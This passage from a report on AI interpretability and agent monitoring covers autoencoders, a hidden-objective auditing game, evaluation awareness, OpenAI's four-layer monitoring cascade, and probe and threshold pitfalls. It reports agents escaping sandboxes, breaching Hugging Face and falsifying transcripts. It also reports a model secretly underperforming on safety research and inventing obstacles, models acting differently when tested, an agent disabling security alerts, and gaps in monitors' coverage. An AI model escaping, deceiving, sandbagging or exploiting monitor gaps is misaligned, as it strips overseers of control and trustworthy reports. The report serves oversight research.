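Google's result says little about audits for unknown problems, since nobody can train a linear probe without labels.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) added a free collection of autoencoders for other researchers, covering every size of its Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection also includes transcoders, related tools that help researchers trace a model's computations over several steps. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

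In training, Google used an idea from the 2025 experiments and added a second penalty for features that fire too often. The first penalty, on the number of active features, controls only the average, so a few features can still be active on a large share of tokens while having no clear meaning. For finding features connected with a behaviour, the team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends autoencoders with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active on each token. It also confirms that basic research on these tools remains a low priority.

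### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can directly test whether tools can discover a problem by deliberately building a misaligned model, because they then know what an auditor should find. In 2025, Anthropic built a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 for an "auditing game" that tried to do whatever it had learned a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that grades another model's answers during training.

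The researchers first trained the variant on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To win the game, an auditor had to discover the common cause of the strange habits, not just notice one of them.

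Some interpretability tools allowed auditors to win, but Anthropic later concluded that the tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the habits to the training data. In a follow-up study, automated auditors using a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's own training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in the original game.

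So the autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for training documents that revealed the model's goal. Such a search can still help a company that holds its own training data. It would help less if the relevant data were very rare, or if the model had developed a goal that no document described.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to investigate Mythos Preview's false "No_macro_used" line. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, describes an activation in a few short passages of English, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

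If h is the original activation, z the description and AR(z) the rebuilt activation, the error is

L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training improves both copies at once, without requiring people to label what any activation means. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring AR(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

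Unmodified copies write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training them on summaries of ordinary text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (error from always guessing the average activation)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average. The summaries brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

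The error term does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

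The researchers also tested the descriptions by using edited versions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" or otherwise followed the edit.

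Because that edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made the word more likely. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than steering in a random direction. This edit did not name the answer, so the result is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used in choosing. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

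#### Success in the auditing game

Anthropic then returned to the model with the hidden objective. This time the auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the model and use tools. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the model's training data, the agent found the hidden objective in 12–15% of attempts. Without the autoencoders, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

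In a typical success, the agent requested a recipe, found the chocolate in it and then examined the activations during the answer. The descriptions referred to known biases of reward models, even though the autoencoder's training text had not included the invented Oxford documents. But the autoencoder started from the audited model's weights, which already encoded some information from those documents.

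This is a real improvement on a difficult task, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The researchers also had an advantage that an ordinary auditor would lack, because they chose a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up the model mentioned some of the individual habits but not the reward model behind them. An auditor facing an unknown problem might have to train several of these expensive tools to find the right layer.

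The autoencoders also helped more with explaining the strange behaviours than with finding them. Agents that had autoencoders did not identify significantly more of these behaviours than agents without them. Searching the pretraining text worked well even without descriptions of activations. A company auditing its own model should therefore try searching its training data first.

#### Invented details and cost

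The descriptions contain many false details. One description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. Another, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. An auditor can catch both errors by checking the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. They found both patterns in claims about the text, so the patterns may not hold as well for claims about a model's reasoning. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which suggests that more training of the same kind won't solve the problem.

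In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers used a second method to check what descriptions of the model's activations suggested. They asked the model to calculate a sum with a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. They also suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. The second method, which traces how features affect an output, supported this account by showing that the earlier calculation influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The model had still reported the result misleadingly, but the evidence did not suggest that it had planned to deceive.

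The other main limit is the amount of computation required. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would produce about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to read and can miss important ones.

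### Evaluation awareness in Claude's system cards

For its system cards, Anthropic uses these tools to investigate whether it can trust good test results, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The problem became prominent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model openly showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in one automated audit, far more than its predecessors. Anthropic also found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a set of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

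Researchers then used steering to suppress such features. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for only part of the improvement in Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

Transformer also reports Anthropic's view that the model was probably not trying to fool its testers. Recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent. The steering experiment can't show which explanation is right. Suppressing a feature for suspicious content may also make a model less careful in general, so some of the extra misbehaviour might have nothing to do with recognising tests. The increase in misbehaviour is still worrying, because it means that ordinary tests can make a model look safer than it is.

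#### Checking the measurement on Opus 4.6

Anthropic used steering to check its measure of Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested. Researchers took the model's activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. They then added the difference to the model's activations to increase awareness, or subtracted it to reduce awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, the share of transcripts in which the descriptions mentioned a test rose or fell as expected.

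Without steering, that share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. In the blackmail test, however, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, so they often missed the part where the model said it suspected a test. They recommend using the measure to compare tests, since an awareness rate of 20% doesn't mean that a model is 20% sure it is being tested.

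#### Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, a summary of the system card titled *Evaluation Awareness* gives a breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's contributions to a test conversation:

| What the researchers detected | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
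| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

About 29% of transcripts showed signs of private awareness. This is higher than the share of turns that showed them, because a transcript counts if even one of its turns does. Anthropic judged the rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in extreme cases.

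The table also allows a rough check on the method. The model voiced awareness in 1.1% of turns, but its activations clearly showed that awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns). If the method misses unspoken awareness as often, the true rate would be well above 6.5%. The comparison can't give a corrected figure, because there are few such turns and spoken and unspoken awareness may differ inside the model.

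Researchers also steered Mythos Preview using directions for emotions, which they derived by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reduced them. An auditor judging by the emotions' names would probably have predicted the reverse.

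The June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations indicates that Mythos 5 represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If that is correct, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not be enough to prevent them.

The card also reports significant rates of unspoken awareness of tests and grading. According to a commentary by Digital Applied (2026), the model was aware of grading without saying so in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of cheating the grader was high, and it was actively trying to exploit the grader in about 6%. Digital Applied also reports that this awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

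#### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The question is more pressing for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 because they often say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a finding about the internals of one should largely apply to the other.

Mythos 5.2 did much better than its predecessors on a test of whether a model stays inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Anthropic weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which the model could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may explain most of this improvement, but a model that more often suspects it is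 being tested may also behave more carefully. Running the same tasks while suppressing evaluation awareness would help separate the two explanations.

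## Running the monitor over working agents

A model can do damage long before its release, because companies train and test it as an agent and their staff use it for real work. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of monitoring agents before release. It expanded this monitoring after an incident that its monitors missed because they were not running.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents ran with reduced safeguards so the tests could measure the full risk, and nobody instructed them to target Hugging Face. They got past the controls isolating them from the internet and coordinated through an improvised message board. *OpenAI* (2026), an article from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, reports that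 they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data.

OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behaviour, but they did not cover these cybersecurity evaluations. The incident therefore exposed a gap in coverage, but it provides no evidence about the monitors' accuracy.

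The later investigation also relied on text, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations. OpenAI told METR that the model was not available for further queries, even to OpenAI's own researchers.

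A probe could have helped with the falsified transcripts because it computes its score while the model generates each token. If the company stores the scores where the agent can't reach them, the agent can't change them by editing a file later.

### Four layers of review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), a post of 29 October, sets out a cascade of four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

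Suppose an agent repairing a program finds an administrator's password in an old log file. Using the password would let the agent finish the job, but nobody has given it permission to do so.

The probes in layer 0 score the agent's activations. OpenAI has tuned them for high recall and accepts the false alarms that result. They should flag this agent, but may also flag one that is only writing a guide to password security.

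Flagged cases go to layer 1, where a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools. Diario TI reports that this reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It could clear the agent if it found that the user had supplied the password.

If the reviewer finds the case suspicious, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. Long-running agents periodically summarise their earlier work to make room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, so the recent conversation may leave out important events. The investigator can read the agent's full history, check the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment. It might discover that the password was part of a security exercise and that the agent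 had been told to use it.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents where someone may need to intervene. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. In the example, a login record would show whether the agent had used the password, whatever it wrote in its transcript. For work that doesn't go through this layer, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert staff directly.

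NDTV Profit reports that when a model triggers a monitor during training, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data, because a lower reward could teach the model to hide the behaviour. The monitoring runs asynchronously, so training continues while investigators work. An agent may act several more times before anyone reviews the first alert.

OpenAI still uses the alerts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run, and tracks them from one training step to the next, according to its *How we measure alignment*. It also studies individual failures in internal work. In one, an agent disabled security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. A probe might have flagged that agent, but someone would have had to read the text to discover the misunderstanding.

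### Why 5% of unflagged activity gets a review

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

The sample allows OpenAI to estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 300 cases that the later layers confirm, and leave a million pieces of activity unflagged. The reviewer reads 50,000 of those, and 10 turn out to be real cases. Each case in the sample represents about 20 in the whole, so the probes have missed about 200. Their estimated recall is

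300 / (300 + 10 / 0.05) = 60%

With only ten cases in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be from about 45% to 76%. Even if the reviewer found no cases among the 50,000, the million could still contain about 60.

The sample is less useful for stopping misbehaviour as it happens. A single bad action that the probes miss has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. If OpenAI samples each stretch of an agent's work separately, misbehaviour that continues over 14 stretches has about a 50% chance of reaching the reviewer, and over 45 stretches the chance is about 90%. If OpenAI samples whole agents, the chance stays at 5% however long the misbehaviour lasts.

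Sampling also misses anything that the reviewer fails to recognise. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of such a failure. When Astra worked on AI safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of a hidden checklist when the work was framed as safety and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities.

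In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour. Sending more such sessions to the same reviewer would not have helped much. One researcher thought Astra probably treated the tasks as suspicious and underperformed instead of refusing openly.

### Work that skips the probes

According to NDTV Profit, internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's frontier (most advanced) models skip layer 0 and go straight to the language-model reviewer. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI's account of the same post doesn't mention the exemption from layer 0.

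The exemption would be a change from the system that OpenAI described on 18 August, whose classifiers ran at every token. That system covered all use of Astra and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. So in August the classifiers apparently ran first even during reinforcement learning.

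NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes flag too much or, since "sensitivity" can also mean recall, that OpenAI doesn't trust them to catch enough. If the probes flagged 60% of a training run, the reviewer would have to read 62% of it, including the random sample, so the probes would save little reading. Training could contribute to either problem because it keeps changing the model, and a probe fitted to an earlier version's activations may work less well on the current one.

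Skipping the probes makes the monitoring stricter, because the reviewer then checks all of the work rather than a selection. But it also means OpenAI, which has working probes, relies on text to decide what to investigate in some of its riskiest work. Evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face incident are not on NDTV Profit's list of exemptions, so the probes presumably still screen them.

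For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now uses the system to monitor every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

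Customers get a more limited version. It monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it can pause a conversation so the user can review it. It doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It doesn't cover some requests made through OpenAI's APIs, and it can have less context when OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in the blog post *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's own alignment is the main protection in large-scale external use, and monitoring is an additional layer.

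### Computing costs and response times

OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing applies only to the work being monitored. If that work made up a third of the computing OpenAI uses to run models, monitoring would add about 7% to the total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the real share. OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost on to customers.

The cost varies considerably with the type of work, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. The estimate also predates the October description, so it may not reflect the cost of sending whole training runs to a language model.

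In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and to stop a run if staff could not clear the alert in that time. By October, high-priority security alerts typically reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert, and some critical alerts could pause the work automatically. But Diario TI reports that OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause activity whenever nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

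False alarms also limit when the system can call staff. It can call them at any hour only for alerts from frontier training. For other alerts, it calls them during working hours, and OpenAI has turned these calls off for internal Codex traffic. A company with a highly accurate monitor would not need such restrictions, so they suggest that many false alarms remain even after several layers of review.

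### A replay of the July incident

To test the expanded system, OpenAI ran it on the behaviour recorded during the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems.

This is a large margin, but OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and had already studied the incident when it expanded the system. The warning would also have helped only if someone had responded. The incident happened during an evaluation, and the October rules appear to limit evaluation alerts to working hours. If so, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the margin in the reconstruction. An alert that triggered an automatic pause would avoid this problem.

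The probes probably did not contribute to the result. A transcript contains text, not activations, so testing the probes would have required saved activations or access to the original model. OpenAI had told METR that the model was unavailable. Unless that changed or OpenAI had saved the activations, the replay could test only the layers that read text and other records.

OpenAI also credits text monitoring in its earlier report on the breach, which Henry quotes. It concludes that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by the time it wrote the report would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

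### The September incident

A live case from 20 September is better evidence because the monitors had to detect it without advance information. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues when it got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system flagged this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing it three minutes after that.

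The system was less successful after the alert, and the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI then searched for similar cases and found some that the monitors had not flagged at the expected severity. In some of these, an agent had sent requests to the internet but failed to get the information it was looking for, and the monitoring system treated that failure as a sign that the agent had not reached the internet. Network logs can correct this kind of mistake, but only if the case reaches layer 3.

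The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports OpenAI's statement that another model, which follows the actions of the model in training, detected the incident. This monitor was a language model, not a probe, which is consistent with NDTV Profit's report that frontier training runs do not use the probes.

OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning after the incident and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It decided not to continue training the model involved.

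In November, the company introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may still run. When a monitoring system asks Control Room to end a job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

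The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. In September, almost all of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started the review. If staff spent that time deciding what to do, a faster shutdown would have made little difference. A monitor that could stop the job on its own would have saved more time. According to The Insider, OpenAI's monitors can now do this for frontier training.

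None of these results measures how well the probes work on agents. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates, although it compares language-model reviewers. Reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the smaller Terra and Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test, but it covered only the system in place up to 21 July, before the expansion.

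### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind monitor their agents

Diario TI (2026) also compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by 30 October about monitoring their own agents. According to the article, only OpenAI's system reads activations.

| Company | What monitors its agents | When the review happens | Published uses of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probes for some work, language models, investigating agents and network logs | During the work, with urgent alerts in minutes | Monitoring of agents, and detection of misuse |
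| Anthropic | Language models that read transcripts | Afterwards, with human review sometimes days later | Detection of misuse, and examination before release |
| Google DeepMind | A prototype for coding agents and a live monitor for the Gemini Spark agent | Afterwards for the prototype, live for Spark | Detection of misuse, and interpretability research |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards. The monitors are weaker than the models they review. A separate monitor checks training data for reward hacking, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor. The company says its monitors can review most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages.

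Anthropic reviews only a random 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic that contained the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, misbehaviour spread over 100 separately sampled pieces of work has only about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample.

Incidents can go undetected for weeks when nobody reviews the work live. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and that the company identified the incident 54 days later while reviewing past activity.

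Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Diario TI reports that in one incident with Mythos 5, METR found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's written justifications may have led the monitor to classify the actions as acceptable. Mythos 5 apparently represents some destructive actions as transgressive, so a probe for that representation might catch actions that the written reasoning makes look harmless, though this is a hypothesis, not a published result.

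Anthropic has the techniques to try monitoring working agents, from its audits and its probes. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that it uses the probes as guardrails on answers. But a probe for weapons requests detects something different from a probe for unauthorised actions, and an audit before release doesn't monitor an agent at work.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its agents. The plan treats the agents as possible insider threats, as a security team might treat employees with access to sensitive systems. It measures monitoring by how much of the agents' work is covered, how well problems are detected and how quickly someone responds. John Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security, told Fortune that part of the plan was already in use, but the company hasn't specified which part.

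The live monitor on Gemini Spark is based on a prototype that reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents. Google found that most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, with no adversarial intent. A probe trained only on deception could easily miss an agent that exceeds its permissions because it has misunderstood them, since that agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

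## Testing whether the monitor can be trusted

A monitor that does well on its builders' test data can still fail when the traffic changes or the company updates the model. Five tests check for these failures.

| Test | What the company does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar data | Scores text from a source, language or format absent from the training data | At the same threshold, recall falls or false alarms rise |
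| Unfamiliar misbehaviour | Leaves one kind of misbehaviour out of training, then tests on it | Recall is much lower for the missing kind than for the others |
| Replayed incident | Runs the record of a past incident through the monitor | The alarm never comes, or comes too late to prevent harm |
| Random audit | Has a stronger reviewer check a sample of unflagged work | The reviewer finds serious cases |
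| Retest after a model change | Repeats the other tests on the new version | Results that held for the old version no longer hold |

Testing on unfamiliar data exposed the averaged probe on Gemini, which missed nearly every attack in a long prompt after training on short ones.

A company can test whether a probe catches unfamiliar misbehaviour by leaving one kind out of its training. Suppose the company has examples of agents deleting files, stealing passwords, disabling logs and faking test results. It trains a probe on three of these kinds and tests it on the fourth, repeating this until it has left out each kind once. If the probe catches every example in three of the tests and 60% in the other, its average recall is still 90%, but the 60% is more useful for judging how poorly it might do on a fifth kind that nobody has labelled.

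Builders can leave out only the kinds of behaviour they have thought of. OpenAI therefore also uses auditor agents, which change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds and adjust their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would still detect and contain this behaviour.

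A replay, such as OpenAI's reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, tests the monitor on one case that the company already understands. A random audit can turn up something new if the reviewer recognises it. Replays can test probes as well as text monitors if the company still has the model. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors did almost equally well whether the activations came from the live run or were recomputed from exactly the same tokens.

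Retesting matters because further training can change how a model represents a concept. The two-number example at the start used a probe with the direction (0.8, 0.6). If an update moved talk of breaking into computers to the direction (0.6, −0.8), a dangerous request might produce the activation (3, −4), which the old probe would score as zero. Even an update that only raised every score by 1 would make a fixed threshold flag more harmless work, though the AUROC would stay the same.

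### Wording instead of intent

A probe can pass a test for the wrong reason. If the malicious examples in its training data are mostly instructions and the harmless ones are mostly conversation, it may learn to detect instructions rather than malice. *False Sense of Security* (2025) investigates this problem in probes meant to detect malicious requests. The probes did poorly on data unlike their training data.

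The researchers first compared the probes with simple classifiers that counted short sequences of words, which performed about as well. They then built cleaned datasets that kept the form of malicious requests but removed the harm. For example, "how to build a bomb" might become "how to build a bookshelf". They also had a language model change the phrasing and sentence structure of instructions while keeping their meaning. The experiments showed that the probes relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words, not on whether the request was harmful.

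A probe with this weakness could flag a recipe and miss a dangerous request that doesn't look like an instruction. That may partly explain why Google's selected probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories.

An easy way to check whether a probe adds anything is to compare it with a classifier that uses only the words. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, Gao found an AUROC of 0.945 for the probe and 0.940 for the word classifier. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught 50% of the high-stakes cases and the word classifier 38%, a difference that could be chance. Combining the two caught 64%, which was clearly better than the word classifier alone. The activations therefore did add useful information, though this could not be seen by comparing the two AUROCs.

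### From a probe score to an alarm

That comparison comes from Gao's October 2026 paper on how well a probe's AUROC predicts its usefulness as an alarm. Gao tested monitors in four settings. In each, he used separate calibration data to try to set thresholds so that no more than 5% or 10% of harmless cases would raise an alarm, with 95% confidence.

| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Recall with a 5% limit on false alarms | Recall with a 10% limit |
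|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message was high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model would refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent would obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web agent would fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

The first two monitors combined activations with information from the text, and the other two used activations alone. The planted instructions came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent uses a tool and finds an attacker's instruction in the result. The agent tried each task ten times. The AUROC in the table is based on individual attempts, while recall is the share of tasks in which at least one unsafe attempt raised an alarm, out of all tasks with unsafe attempts. At the 5% limit, the monitor caught none of the 38 tasks with unsafe attempts.

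A monitor can rank cases well and still have zero recall when false positives are limited to 5%. Suppose six of 100 harmless cases score 10, the other 94 score 1, and all 10 harmful cases score 5. Each harmful case outranks 94% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags the six harmless cases that score 10, which exceeds the 5% limit.

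The thresholds also worked less well on new tasks. Gao's main activation monitor for AgentDojo, which read only the last token, had a threshold meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate. In the test it raised false alarms on 14 of 75 tasks, or 19%. If the calibration and test tasks had been alike, a rate at least that high would have occurred about 0.2% of the time.

#### Repeated checks

Agents make false alarms harder to control because a monitor may check them many times during one task. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

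1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. To keep the chance at 5% over ten checks, the company would need a rate of about 0.5% per check. Real checks on the same task tend to give the same result, so the overall chance may be lower, but a company can't calculate it from the rate for a single check.

#### How much harmless data a threshold needs

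A strict limit on false alarms also requires enough harmless data. Suppose a company sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. To be 95% sure that the real false positive rate is no higher than α, it needs

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05

A 5% limit on the false positive rate therefore requires at least 59 cases, a 10% limit at least 29, and a 0.1% limit about 3,000. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task would not count as ten. The web-agent test had only 23 cases, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting this as a perfect false positive rate would have been misleading.

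Choosing a probe by its AUROC can mean choosing the worse monitor. In one exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with a 10% limit on false positives, its recall rose from 78% to 81% and it raised fewer false alarms. A version designed for a 5% limit did worse, so the method does not always help.

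An AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in use. Readers also need its recall and false positive rate at the threshold used in practice, counted per task if the monitor watches agents, and they need to know whether that threshold was chosen on separate data. Gao's AgentDojo test used one small model and one kind of attack, and it included 38 harmful cases instead of the 40 he had planned. It is good evidence that AUROC can mislead, but weak evidence that activation monitors usually fail on agents.

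### What the original activations add

A monitor may be accurate even without the activations that produced the behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues tested this in another October 2026 paper by giving monitors activations from altered reruns of the same conversations.

In one task, a user asked whether the writer of an online account of a personal dispute was in the wrong, and hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The other task used the proposed code change with a planted instruction to accept it. The models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The monitors were small sets of extra weights that became active only after the answer, so they could not influence it.

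The researchers trained separate monitors on the original activations and on activations from three kinds of rerun. They paraphrased the text in one rerun and put the whole exchange inside a single user message in another. In the third, they only added a note at the start telling the model it was reading a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

On the disputes task with Qwen3 14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with either rerun that kept the exact text, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all the models and both tasks, the original activations always did best on average, but they beat the best rerun by no more than 0.014.

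The advantage was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed how the model would have answered without the hint. All the monitors did worse on these cases. The AUROC of a simpler method, which used only how strongly the model had preferred one answer over the other, fell by up to 0.275. These cases are a useful stress test because a company's monitor could get a high overall score mostly from easier ones.

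Even a headline AUROC of 0.96 doesn't establish that a company's monitor has found a hidden cause of the behaviour, because much of the useful information may be available to anyone who can run the transcript through the same model again. The company should publish the monitor's accuracy on both the original runs and such reruns, along with results on cases where the original run makes a difference.

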